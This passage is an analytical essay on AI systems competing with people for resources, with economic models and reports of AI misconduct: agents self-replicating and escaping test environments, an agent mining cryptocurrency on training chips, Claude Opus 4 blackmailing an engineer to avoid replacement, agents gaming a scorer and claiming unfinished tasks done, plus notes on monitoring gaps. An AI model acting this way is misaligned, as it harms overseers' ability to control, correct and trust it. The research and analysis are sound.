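A court that wants to punish an AI first has to work out which AI to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest admits to approving the connection.

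The proposed solution is the *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI can act for it only by presenting a secure digital certificate, so investigators can trace each action to an A-corp and its human owner. The owner may be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The A-corp is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues build on the instrumental convergence thesis by adding a *resource constraint thesis*: an AI's resources, above all its compute, limit what it can achieve. If an A-corp owns an AI's compute, a court that makes the A-corp pay damages also leaves the AI less able to reach its goals. Even an AI that doesn't care about the law then has a reason to obey it. The managing AI also has a reason to be careful about which other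 AI systems it lets use the certificate, since one with different goals might spend the A-corp's assets on those goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to run out of money, leaving ones that pursue a consistent set of goals and respond predictably to penalties.

This uses an A-corp's need for resources, which earlier sections treated as the source of the danger, to control it. How well this works depends on how much the A-corp has to lose. Suppose breaking the law would bring an A-corp \$2 million, and it has a 25% chance of getting caught. Damages deter it only if they exceed \$8 million. If the A-corp holds just \$5 million, the most it can expect to lose is \$1.25 million, so it breaks the law. An A-corp could exploit this by keeping few assets and passing its profits to another entity, as some human businesses do. Regulators could respond by requiring each A-corp to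 hold a minimum amount of capital.

Competition between A-corps removes those that waste compute, but it also removes those that give too much of it away. The survivors may obey the law reliably and still put every spare dollar into their own expansion, as in Chassang's model, unless their owners insist on dividends.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

People can gain from trading with AI systems only if they have something to sell. They could sell land or other property, but only once. After that, Salib and Goldstein say, the peace depends on human labour keeping some value. They argue that labour could keep some value even if AI systems become better than people at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than another worker would.

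Suppose that an hour of compute can produce research worth \$50 to an AI system, or it can run a robot that repairs five servers. A person can repair only one server in an hour. The AI is five times as fast, but each repair it makes uses a fifth of an hour of compute and so costs it \$10 of research. It would therefore gain by paying a person any amount below \$10 per repair, and a person with nothing better to do would gain by accepting. At \$6, for example, the AI saves \$4 on each repair. (This ignores the cost of the robot.)

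Now suppose the person needs \$8 an hour for food and housing.

| | Research from an hour of compute | Servers the AI repairs in an hour of compute | Most it would pay a person per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | \$50 | 5 | \$10 |
| AI becomes ten times better at research only | \$500 | 5 | \$100 |
| AI becomes ten times better at repairs only | \$50 | 50 | \$1 |
| AI becomes ten times better at both | \$500 | 50 | \$10 |

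The person and the AI can both gain from trade in every row. But if the AI improves only at repairs, the most it will pay is \$1 an hour, and nobody can live on that. Comparative advantage guarantees that a worker is better off accepting a trade than refusing it, but the wage can still be below the *subsistence level*, the resources a person needs to keep existing.

An essay from the research organisation Epoch AI estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. The economist Noah Smith is more optimistic. According to Salib and Goldstein, he expects AI systems to be so good at their most valuable work that using them for anything else would be very expensive, leaving well-paid work for people. Salib and Goldstein add that when technology makes most goods cheap, spending can shift towards whatever still needs slow human labour. Restrepo's proof that total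 wages never fall below their earlier level also supports the optimists, but it fails if AI systems compete for land or energy that workers need.

Salib and Goldstein accept a similar limit. If an AI is short of chips, it can pay people in food or electricity, which it can easily spare. But suppose it is short of electricity, and a repair would take it 1 kilowatt-hour, while a person would need 3 kilowatt-hours' worth of food and heating to do the same job. The AI would give up at most 1 kilowatt-hour for the repair, so it would never pay a person enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein write that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a capable AI would help to invent fusion power first, which would leave chips as the main shortage. That is possible, but seizing existing power stations might be quicker.

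Barnett's argument depends less on wages. He expects human labour to matter less and less to the economy, but thinks people could still retire comfortably, living on what they own or on what a government gives them. Their security would depend on AI systems continuing to respect human property when they no longer need human work.

### When taking pays better than trading

In the discussion under Barnett's post, one critic compares his argument to giving burglars money so that they won't have to sneak in at night. An AI with property rights can make more paperclips than one without, but an AI that has property rights and also breaks the law in secret might make more still. The critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus that kills the people who are mismanaging its business, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If getting caught means losing everything,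 the expected result is

$$0.6\times 2=1.2$$

times its present wealth, so it releases the virus. The chance of getting caught would have to be above 50% to deter it.

Barnett answers that the rules only need to make cooperation worthwhile for most AI systems, and that in the near future a pandemic would cause a recession and a human backlash. He also cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents can usually find a settlement both prefer to war, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40%.

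The same calculation gives people much less when the AI is stronger. If it had a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5% of resources, it would expect

$$0.95\times 95\%\approx 90\%$$

from fighting, and would not accept a settlement that left people with more than about 10%. With a 99.9% chance of winning and 0.1% destroyed, people could keep at most about 0.2%. In the earlier example, where the world's wealth had grown to 10,000 units, that would be 20 units, about a fifth of the 95 they started with. There is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war, but it may leave people with less than they need, just as the wage from a worthwhile trade may. Barnett's critic calls such a settlement extortion and notes that the AI could come back for more. Nor can people bargain over an attack that they don't know is coming.

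The critic also doubts that human institutions would work with a population of AI systems. Most people never seriously consider murder or fraud, because they care about the approval of those around them. This keeps most police officers and judges honest, so they can deal with the few people who don't care. If nearly everyone in a society lacked that motive, it would be hard to say who would guard the weapons. Barnett thinks that people learned respect for property and contracts over many generations because it worked, and that AI systems facing similar problems would learn it too. Another commenter points to companies and states, which pursue their interests ruthlessly but mostly within rules. The critic replies that companies also lobby to weaken those rules, and that the people who run them need breathable air, while an AI that controls an A-corp does not.

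Barnett has a different answer for the distant future, when AI systems could remove people easily. He argues that they would have little reason to, because people would be no more of an obstacle to them than hunter-gatherers are to anyone today. But farmers and states had little to fear from hunter-gatherers and still took most of their land because they wanted it. Barnett considers the similar case of wild animals, which lose their homes when people clear forests, and gives three reasons why people might fare better: people can negotiate, AI systems might protect weaker agents because newer systems will one day overtake them too, and people might enhance themselves enough to keep up. The second reason requires AI systems to care what happens to them once they are obsolete, and to believe that their successors will follow their example.

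Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems of moderate power, which could hurt people badly but would also suffer in a fight. Weak systems need no incentive to behave, because people can control them anyway. Rights would not restrain a system strong enough to defeat everyone with almost no losses, and then, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become that strong. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons, and it might have to report what it used its compute for. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might not yet have hurt anyone. They also suggest a mechanism that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would harm an AI far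 more than it would harm people.

These duties only work if somebody can see what the AI is doing. They also restore some of the control that Barnett hopes rights would make less necessary, because an AI that wants to improve itself has the same reason to hide that aim as one that wants to own property.

### Copies and votes

A human population growing at 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. A million AI workers that doubled every year would outnumber the world's eight billion people after 13 years. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy themselves without oversight, since a large group of copies working together might no longer have reason to stay at peace with humans.

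Barnett replies that any growing population has this problem eventually. Even at 1% a year, the human population would grow by a factor of more than $10^{43}$ in 10,000 years. People could agree to limit both human and AI populations, or they could rely on property rights. With property rights, the price of compute and energy would rise as resources ran short, until making another copy was no longer worthwhile. But whoever makes a copy may not bear the full cost if later generations have to support it or share resources with it.

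Prices also stop the growth only once a new copy earns barely enough to cover its running costs. If anyone may make a copy that can cover those costs, people will keep adding copies until that point, and the competition will push down pay for any work the copies can do. People who own land or data centres may be richer than ever, while those who do similar work for a living earn no more than it costs to run a machine. A limit on copying could prevent this, but owners of profitable AI systems would want to be exempt.

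If people's share of wealth shrinks, their share of power could shrink too. One of Barnett's critics expects that a large AI population with some rights would press for more, including the vote, and might then remove the laws that protect a human minority. Even if people stayed rich, the critic says, they might be living in a "golden cage". Barnett distinguishes a peaceful loss of relative influence, in which people's lives still improve, from a violent overthrow, and accepts the peaceful loss more readily. But a peaceful loss can make an overthrow easier, because people who have lost most of their influence may be unable to defend the laws that make them rich.

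Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should be allowed to vote. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without the vote can still own property and enforce contracts, and that governments rarely tax them into ruin because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. If AI systems ended up making the laws, people would need the same protection. It would work only while people had something to offer, and sometimes it fails even then. Elsewhere in the article, Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Portugal's trade suffered, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there, but the Inquisition had little reason to stop because it kept the money.

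### Whether an AI's needs would count morally

Barnett rejects the assumption made so far that resources going to a self-directed AI are a loss unless people get something in return. If an AI has preferences and plans as sophisticated as a person's, he sees no good reason to give them less weight because it runs on a computer. People are content to let a child grow up, become rich and gain power, and he asks why they should refuse the same freedom to an AI with a similar mind. A critic replies that most people today want their human descendants to control the future, and that this wish also counts under Barnett's own theory, which gives weight to preferences.

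In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom ask what would follow if minds that run on computers had stronger moral claims than any person. Such a mind might get much more well-being than a person from the same resources, or people might be able to create millions of them cheaply. Suppose a unit of electricity did ten times as much good for a digital mind as for a household. A rule that always sent electricity where it did the most good would give the household none until the digital minds' needs were largely met. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that giving them everything they seemed to be owed could be disastrous for humanity. They therefore want people to plan which kinds of minds to create.

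Salib and Goldstein try to avoid the question of whether AI systems matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a being to matter or whether it must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. A government could grant AI systems property and contract rights without settling either dispute, because those rights depend only on how an AI behaves. If AI systems did turn out to matter morally, the same rights would let them pursue what was good for them, which they might know better than people do.

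In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that if AI systems matter morally, designing them to serve people gladly would impair their autonomy. This is a moral reason against creating them, though other reasons could outweigh it. If he is right, designing AI systems to want only what their owners want could prevent competition over resources but still wrong the systems.

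## Whether today's AI systems seek resources for themselves

The four views disagree about whether AI systems will come to want resources for themselves, and by late 2026 tests and accidents had produced some evidence on this. The evidence is easy to misread because an agent's *capability*, what it can do when told to, differs from its *propensity*, what it tends to do without being told. If a tester tells an AI agent to rent a server and it does, the test shows only capability. Agents that developers build to earn money for their own running costs fall in between, because nobody tells them to rent a particular server, but someone gave them the goal that leads them to rent it.

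### Copying on request

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, built *RepliBench* to measure how close AI agents are to replicating themselves across the internet. *RepliBench* divides replication into four parts: getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on other computers, obtaining the money or compute to run it, and keeping it running for a long time without people regaining control. The tests cover these parts with 20 families of tasks. In one family, an agent has to open an account with a company that rents out servers. In another, it has to install a copy on a network of machines, and the copy then has to do the same.

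The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. This scoring is generous, because a model gets credit for a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time scores

$$1-(1-0.067)^{10}\approx 50\%.$$

A system trying to replicate outside a test might not get ten attempts, since a failed payment or login can alert somebody.

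The models did best on tasks with clear interfaces. They rented servers of a suitable size, handled cryptocurrency and persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed a simulated identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded in *RepliBench* that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and some refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

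AISI tested the four parts separately. A model that cannot do one part probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do each part might still fail to do all four in a row. If it had an 80% chance of success at each part, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), reports that agents running on two models anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, made working copies of themselves. The Llama agents succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agents in 90%, according to a summary by the blogger bernardogv. A critique, *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, objects that there were few trials and that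 the task was rather trivial. The task consisted mostly of copying a running system to another file system in about 30 steps, using skills that language models were known to have.

A second Fudan paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), describes its test as the first to cover self-replication from start to finish, and notes that earlier evaluations had found no system able to do it. The Fudan and AISI results conflict less than this suggests, because copying files to a place the agent can already reach is much easier than obtaining a new computer and keeping it, which is where AISI's models failed.

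In May 2026 the US research group Palisade Research reported that agents it had told to copy an AI system onto deliberately vulnerable machines succeeded 81% of the time, up from 6% a year earlier, according to the Albanian news site Albeu and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

### Fifteen television boxes

A copy also needs a computer powerful enough to run it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on whether cheap household devices were powerful enough. Its researchers bought 15 television boxes for about \$55 each and ran one model across all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or roughly 25,000 words a day, which is very slow for an agent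 that has to plan and check its work.

The researchers also released an agent on a closed network of eight simulated devices. A large model called GLM-5.2 set up an AI model on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too big to fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model. None of the other downloadable models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so the experiment did not show a system copying itself. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the researchers acknowledge that they made break-ins easy by leaving the devices without passwords. Anthropic has not seen a full rogue replicator, but estimates that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

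Anthropic found that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. This bears on the argument from selection because the notes made later copies better at spreading without any change to the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers agents that spread by copying only their instructions and files. These are tiny compared with a model's weights, which some developers also guard. Such an agent would be easy to copy but would need somebody else's model to run on, and the company providing that model could cut it off.

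### Who pays for a runaway copy

Renting a server usually requires a payment method and sometimes proof of identity. Albeu, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that researchers still consider finding and paying for servers a significant obstacle to AI copies surviving outside the laboratory. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely somewhere already set up to run powerful models. An AI company already pays for the servers, software and electricity in its own data centre.

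Playtech's Romanian article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* ("A runaway AI has a problem too") points out that a system could also avoid the bill by using hijacked machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 15 television boxes draws 5 watts, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the model's output would sell for 50 cents per million tokens. In a day, the boxes would produce output worth less than 2 cents and use 27 cents' worth of electricity. A business would lose money running them, but a system that did not pay for the electricity would have no reason to stop.

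The people paying for the electricity might not notice either. Scripps News mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap television boxes, infected with malicious software. At 15 boxes per copy, 2 million boxes could host about 133,000 copies of the model. Running them would use \$36,000 worth of electricity a day, of which each household would pay less than 2 cents.

So far this is a calculation about what could happen. According to Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, AI systems have already broken into other computers and broken out of the environments meant to contain them, but full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside are still hypothetical. A copy that kept itself running on stolen electricity would be an example of full escape, and Gray's worry is close to infiltration.

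### Whether an agent can earn its keep

Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent template described earlier, is meant to fund, improve and copy itself with no human operator. A key question is whether any such agent makes enough money to support itself.

An AI system seeking resources for itself faces legal and practical obstacles. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) states that current agents cannot hold assets or receive payments directly. A cryptocurrency wallet gets around part of this, but a bank, freelance marketplace or cloud provider can still ask who the customer is, and may ban an account if it finds that no person is behind it.

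Qu and colleagues relay one measured figure for earnings. A developer reported on LinkedIn that an AI agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about \$200 in a week, or 10 cents per post. They also cite an operating cost of roughly \$1 an hour, which the company MiniMax reports for one of its models. An agent running all week at that price would have a surplus of

$$\$200-168\times\$1=\$32.$$

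The two figures describe different systems and come from their developers, so they are not evidence that any agent has made \$32. On these figures, the agent could no longer cover its costs if revenue fell by more than 16%, perhaps because other agents had begun publishing similar posts. The calculation also leaves out the human work of building the agent and the cost of training the model. An agent that could pay only its running costs would depend on somebody else to develop its successor.

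An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. Suppose it earns either \$400 or nothing each week, with equal chances, for an average of \$200. If it starts with only one week's costs in reserve, it has a 50% chance of being unable to pay for the second week. With four weeks' costs in reserve, it would run out after four weeks only if it earned nothing in any of them, which has about a 6% chance of happening. An agent told to keep itself going therefore has good reason to save. Someone who saw only its growing balance might think it had become greedy, when it was doing what its developer asked.

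Making copies requires a larger surplus. If each new copy needs a week's costs to get started, the agent has to save for more than five weeks to afford one. Qu and colleagues give a condition for a lineage of such agents to persist,

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

which means that new copies must start up faster than other people shut them down. In the example, every copy can pay for 0.19 new ones a week. If cloud providers closed more than 19% of the copies each week, the lineage would shrink, even though every copy was profitable. This is also roughly what it would take for a lineage to restore itself without human help, the ability that weakens selection for helpfulness in Lo and Zhao's model.

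Qu and colleagues cite tests in which agents earned enough from a range of tasks to cover their costs. But they warn of an evidence gap, because most of these tests set one isolated task at a time, whereas an agent that depended on its income would have to find work, deal with several platforms and adapt when prices or rules changed. Existing agents with their own wallets mostly rely on issuing *meme coins*, cryptocurrencies whose value depends on jokes and publicity, which is a fragile source of income. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, is the best-known example of an agent with money, but attracting speculators doesn't show that an agent can sell work for more than it costs to produce.

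Even a profitable agent of this kind would show only that it could follow an instruction to survive, not that AI systems develop that aim by themselves. A more revealing test would be for the developer to change the instruction and tell the agent to hand over its savings and shut down. An agent that had been saving on the developer's behalf would comply, while one that moved the money to a wallet the developer could not reach would be keeping it for itself. Qu and colleagues expect a less dramatic drift, in which an agent told to make money discovers that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. That agent would still be pursuing its developer's goal, though possibly in ways the developer never wanted.

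### Telling the task from the system

An agent's tendency to seek resources for itself is harder to test, because it may need extra resources for an ordinary task. Its behavior is more informative once the task no longer gives it a reason to seek them.

| Situation | If the resources serve the task | If they serve the system |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | The agent releases the servers | It keeps them running or hides them |
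| More compute cannot improve the result | It takes no more | It takes more anyway |
| Money is left over | It returns the money or leaves it alone | It spends the money on backups or copies |

A careless agent might leave a server running simply because nobody told it to clean up, so that observation alone can mislead. If the agent hid the server, renewed the rental or copied itself there, that would be much stronger evidence that it was seeking resources for itself.

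*AI Agent Blows \$6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an AI agent whose operator told it to scan a network run by hobbyists. In one day in May 2026, it rented five powerful servers from Amazon and ran up a bill of \$6,531, which Amazon later reduced to \$1,894. Cross says a server costing \$5 to \$10 a month could have done the job. The agent had access to a payment account and no spending limit, and a limit would have prevented most of the damage. The report comes from a small website. Nothing in it suggests that the agent rented the servers for anything other than the scan. An agent can therefore waste a lot of electricity and money without having any needs of its own.

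### Mining in training

The clearest report of an agent using compute for something nobody asked for is *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs software, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers for probing internal networks and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

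The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning, without a clear pattern, over several training runs. When the researchers checked the times against their training records, the traffic behind them consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one case it had opened a connection to an outside computer. It had also diverted graphics chips from training to mining, which raised the project's costs. According to the paper, the task instructions included none of this, and the tasks did not require it.

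Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with the instrumental convergence thesis, and the researchers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training. But mining is instrumental only if the coins help the agent do something else. *Let It Flow* does not say how much the agent mined, who would have received the coins or whether the agent tried to spend them. During a short training episode, coins would have been little use unless the agent could buy something that helped it finish the task. Mining also left less compute for training.

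Trial and error could also explain the mining. An agent that tries very many actions will sometimes try strange ones, and the text that language models learn from includes many accounts of people mining on powerful chips. If that is what happened, the mining served neither the task nor the agent. The wallet address would help settle this. If the agent copied it from an example on a web page, the coins would have gone to a stranger. If the agent had created the wallet, kept the key for later episodes and used the coins to rent compute, that would be strong evidence that it was gathering resources for itself.

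The Alibaba incident is evidence against the claim that AI systems consume resources only to meet their owners' demand, because an agent used the company's chips in a way its researchers did not want. A firewall detected this before the researchers did. The incident is weaker evidence for a drive to acquire resources, because an agent can divert compute without having any further use for the proceeds.

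### Tests of resistance to being replaced

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a scenario where the model learned that it might be replaced. The model blackmailed an engineer (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*), and did so in 84% of runs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for Anthropic, said that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied.

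Researchers disagree about what such results mean. AISI, summarising several studies of deception and attempted escape, suggests that models can recognise that independence from human oversight is useful for many aims. It thinks limited capabilities, rather than a lack of motivation, may be the main barrier to models gaining that independence in the real world. If so, the low scores on identity checks would not fully offset the concern raised by progress on the RepliBench tasks.

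The tests may instead measure how a model responds to unusual instructions. Anthropic attributed some of Apollo's findings to a fault in the version Apollo tested, which followed harmful instructions too readily. A model with that fault could act ruthlessly when a story called for it, even if it didn't care about its own survival. This is only partly reassuring, because a model acting out a fight for survival on real servers would use as much electricity as one that was trying to survive.

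The Fudan experiments are similarly ambiguous. Pan and colleagues describe a capability when they report that their systems could copy themselves to avoid shutdown and could create a chain of copies to improve their chances of survival. According to the critique of their paper, it is also unclear how often the systems succeeded at either.

A better test would give the system no task-related reason to avoid being shut down. Testers could announce the shutdown after the system had finished its work, give it no further goal, and tell it plainly to allow the shutdown. The situation should also be ordinary enough that the system doesn't treat it as fiction. If the system still resisted, that would suggest it wanted to continue for its own sake, but if the resistance disappeared, that would support Russell's account of the coffee robot.

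### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier, which broke out of a test environment in July 2026, took resources on a much larger scale. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, Russell says they then took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

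METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, says that the agents did what they were trained to do and that the test environment's security was extremely lax.

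Given these accounts, the agents probably did not seek Hugging Face's servers for upkeep or copies. But the resources may not have served OpenAI either. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could solve security problems. Studying the scorer might raise an agent's score without improving its ability to solve them, and would make the score less useful to OpenAI. The definition of self-directed use covers a system's own aims as well as its upkeep. If the agents sought a high score against OpenAI's interests, their use of compute was self-directed, although the aim came from training and might have lasted only as long as the test.

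Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, expects more of this. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces lectures in which he argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for a complete takeover.

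Those differences matter for competition over resources. An agent that seeks a high score on one test would gain little from controlling a power station. But a model rewarded on millions of tasks in training might come to seek high scores in general. As long as people kept testing it, it could then gain from controlling the computers that produce the scores. The July agents showed some sign of the narrower aim and much less of the broader one.

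OpenAI could test whether the agents broke out to learn how the scorer worked by giving similar agents a full description of it at the start. If that was the reason, most of them should now stay inside. OpenAI could also tell them that nobody would score the task. If agents still broke out and seized compute, their behavior would need another explanation, and it would be more plausible that they wanted to keep the compute.

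### What a clean record would show

After finding that one of its own models had attacked a real organisation's systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then examined more closely. The search found four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner, which had wrongly told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude was attacking computers because that was its task.

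Four incidents in 481 million records is a low rate, but in many of those records the model had no chance to take anything. The scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that stayed inside its environment and used more compute than its task needed, as ROME did when it used the training chips for mining. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, which is a weakness if models tend to overlook the same things.

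Small tests have the opposite problem. Suppose an agent seeks resources for itself in one run out of 10,000. A test with 100 runs would miss this about 99% of the time, since

$$0.9999^{100}\approx 0.99.$$

If customers then ran the agent a million times, about 100 runs would include such an attempt. Most of those attempts might fail at the first identity check, but a lineage could begin if just one obtained a server, paid for it or hid the bill, and left a copy with the same tendency.

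## When machines and people draw on the same scarce resources

If AI systems earned enough to cover their own costs and multiplied, people would not necessarily have less, since more machines can make more goods. But people can end up with less when they and the machines need the same input and investment cannot expand its supply, or can do so only slowly. Economists call such an input a *fixed factor*. Land is the usual example, and electricity can be one until new power stations are built. *Rent* is the income that the owner of a fixed factor receives because it is scarce.

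For most of history, land limited how many people could live. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek's article for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes this Malthusian age, named after the economist Thomas Malthus. Land was the most valuable resource, and labour was worth little because the population could grow until the land could support no more people. Industrialisation ended that age in rich countries. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) explains how it could return if machines multiply too.

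### One rule for people and machines

Most economic models treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek drops this distinction. In his model, both people and machines absorb resources, supply labour, and become more or less numerous depending on how much they absorb. If there are $L_i$ entities of one kind now and each absorbs $x_i$, the number in the next period is

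$$L_i' = G_i(x_i)\,L_i.$$

The growth function $G_i$ equals 1 when each entity gets exactly its subsistence level $s_i$. It leaves open why machines absorb resources. They might want to grow, selection might have favoured machines that absorb resources, or an owner might be paying for them.

In the simplest version there is one good, which serves as food for people and upkeep for machines, and total output is

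$$Y=T^{a}\,(A_hL_h+A_mL_m)^{1-a}.$$

Here $T$ is the amount of land, $L_h$ and $L_m$ are the numbers of people and machines, and $A_h$ and $A_m$ are their productivities. The land's owners receive a share $a$ of output as rent, and the rest goes to labour. Machines can do everything people do, so only the total amount of work matters. The economy can sustain a combination of people and machines if output just covers what they all need:

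$$s_hL_h+s_mL_m=Y.$$

All the efficient combinations that satisfy this equation form a frontier, and the economy's place on it determines how many people there are.

Suppose $a=1/2$, $T$, $A_h$, $s_h$ and $s_m$ all equal 1, and a machine does the work of four people, so that $A_m=4$. These values are invented, and one unit of people could stand for a billion. With no machines, the equation becomes $L_h=\sqrt{L_h}$, so the land supports 1 unit of people. Each person gets half their living from wages and half from rent.

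Now let people own all the land and add machines whenever that pays. One more machine adds output of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{L_h+4L_m}}$$

and needs 1 for its upkeep. People therefore stop adding machines when $L_h+4L_m=4$, at which point output is 2. Since people and machines each need 1, there must also be 2 units of them in total, which gives 4/3 units of people and 2/3 of machines. The machines have made room for a third more people.

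If machines hold some of the land, they can spend the rent on more machines than people would have chosen.

| Who receives the land rent | Output | People | Machines | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| People | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| People 56%, machines 44% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Machines | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1/8 |

Output is highest in the last row, where no people are left. A person added to that economy would earn 1/8 of what they need to live. The economy runs without human customers because the machines use all 4 units they produce. Korinek calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand.

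### Why owning the machines is not enough

When people receive all the rent, a machine produces 1 unit and uses 1 unit, so an owner who collects its wage and pays for its upkeep has nothing left over. If the machine were legally free, it would earn 1 unit, spend it all on its own upkeep, and never save anything. Korinek therefore describes this point on the frontier either as one where people own everything, including the machines, or as one where the machines are "emancipated but broke". Resources go to the same places either way, so their allocation in this model depends on who receives the rent.

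So owning machines does not protect someone who has no land. Suppose people limit births and stay at 1 unit. If they own all the land, they run 0.75 units of machines, output is 2, and people have 1.25 each on average. But if half the people own all the land, each of them gets 2.25 while everyone else gets only the wage of 0.25. Giving each landless person a machine would not help, because it would earn only enough to cover its upkeep.

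Even before the machines arrived, the landless earned a wage of 1/2, which is below subsistence, and the machines then halved it. Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall does not apply here, because workers who left the AI economy would have to take some land with them. Compute owners in Restrepo's model also do much better than machine owners in Korinek's. Machines are profitable while they are scarce, but in Korinek's long run people and machines keep adding machines until the profit is gone and only land still earns a return.

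More productive machines widen the gap between owners and non-owners. With $A_m=100$ and people still at 1 unit, the wage falls to 1% of subsistence, but average consumption rises to about 25 times subsistence if people own the land.

Less productive machines can be worse for people as a whole. In Korinek's model, adding machines to a human economy helps people only if

$$(1-a)\frac{A_m}{s_m}>\frac{A_h}{s_h},$$

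which in the example means that a machine must do the work of more than two people. A machine that does the work of 1.5 adds 0.75 to the output of the human-only economy and uses 1, so no owner would run it for profit. If such machines existed anyway, because they held land or because somebody subsidised them, each tenth of a unit would displace about a twentieth of a unit of people. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes the two cases as competition and symbiosis. Symbiosis has a limit, though, because in the example machines beyond the first 2/3 of a unit reduce the number of people.

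### Three conditions for human survival

Korinek then lets machines become more and more productive and allows for many goods instead of one. He states that human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. People stay at the point on the frontier where they are most numerous, so machines have no property rights.
2. The fixed factors that go into people's consumption goods are of no value to machines.
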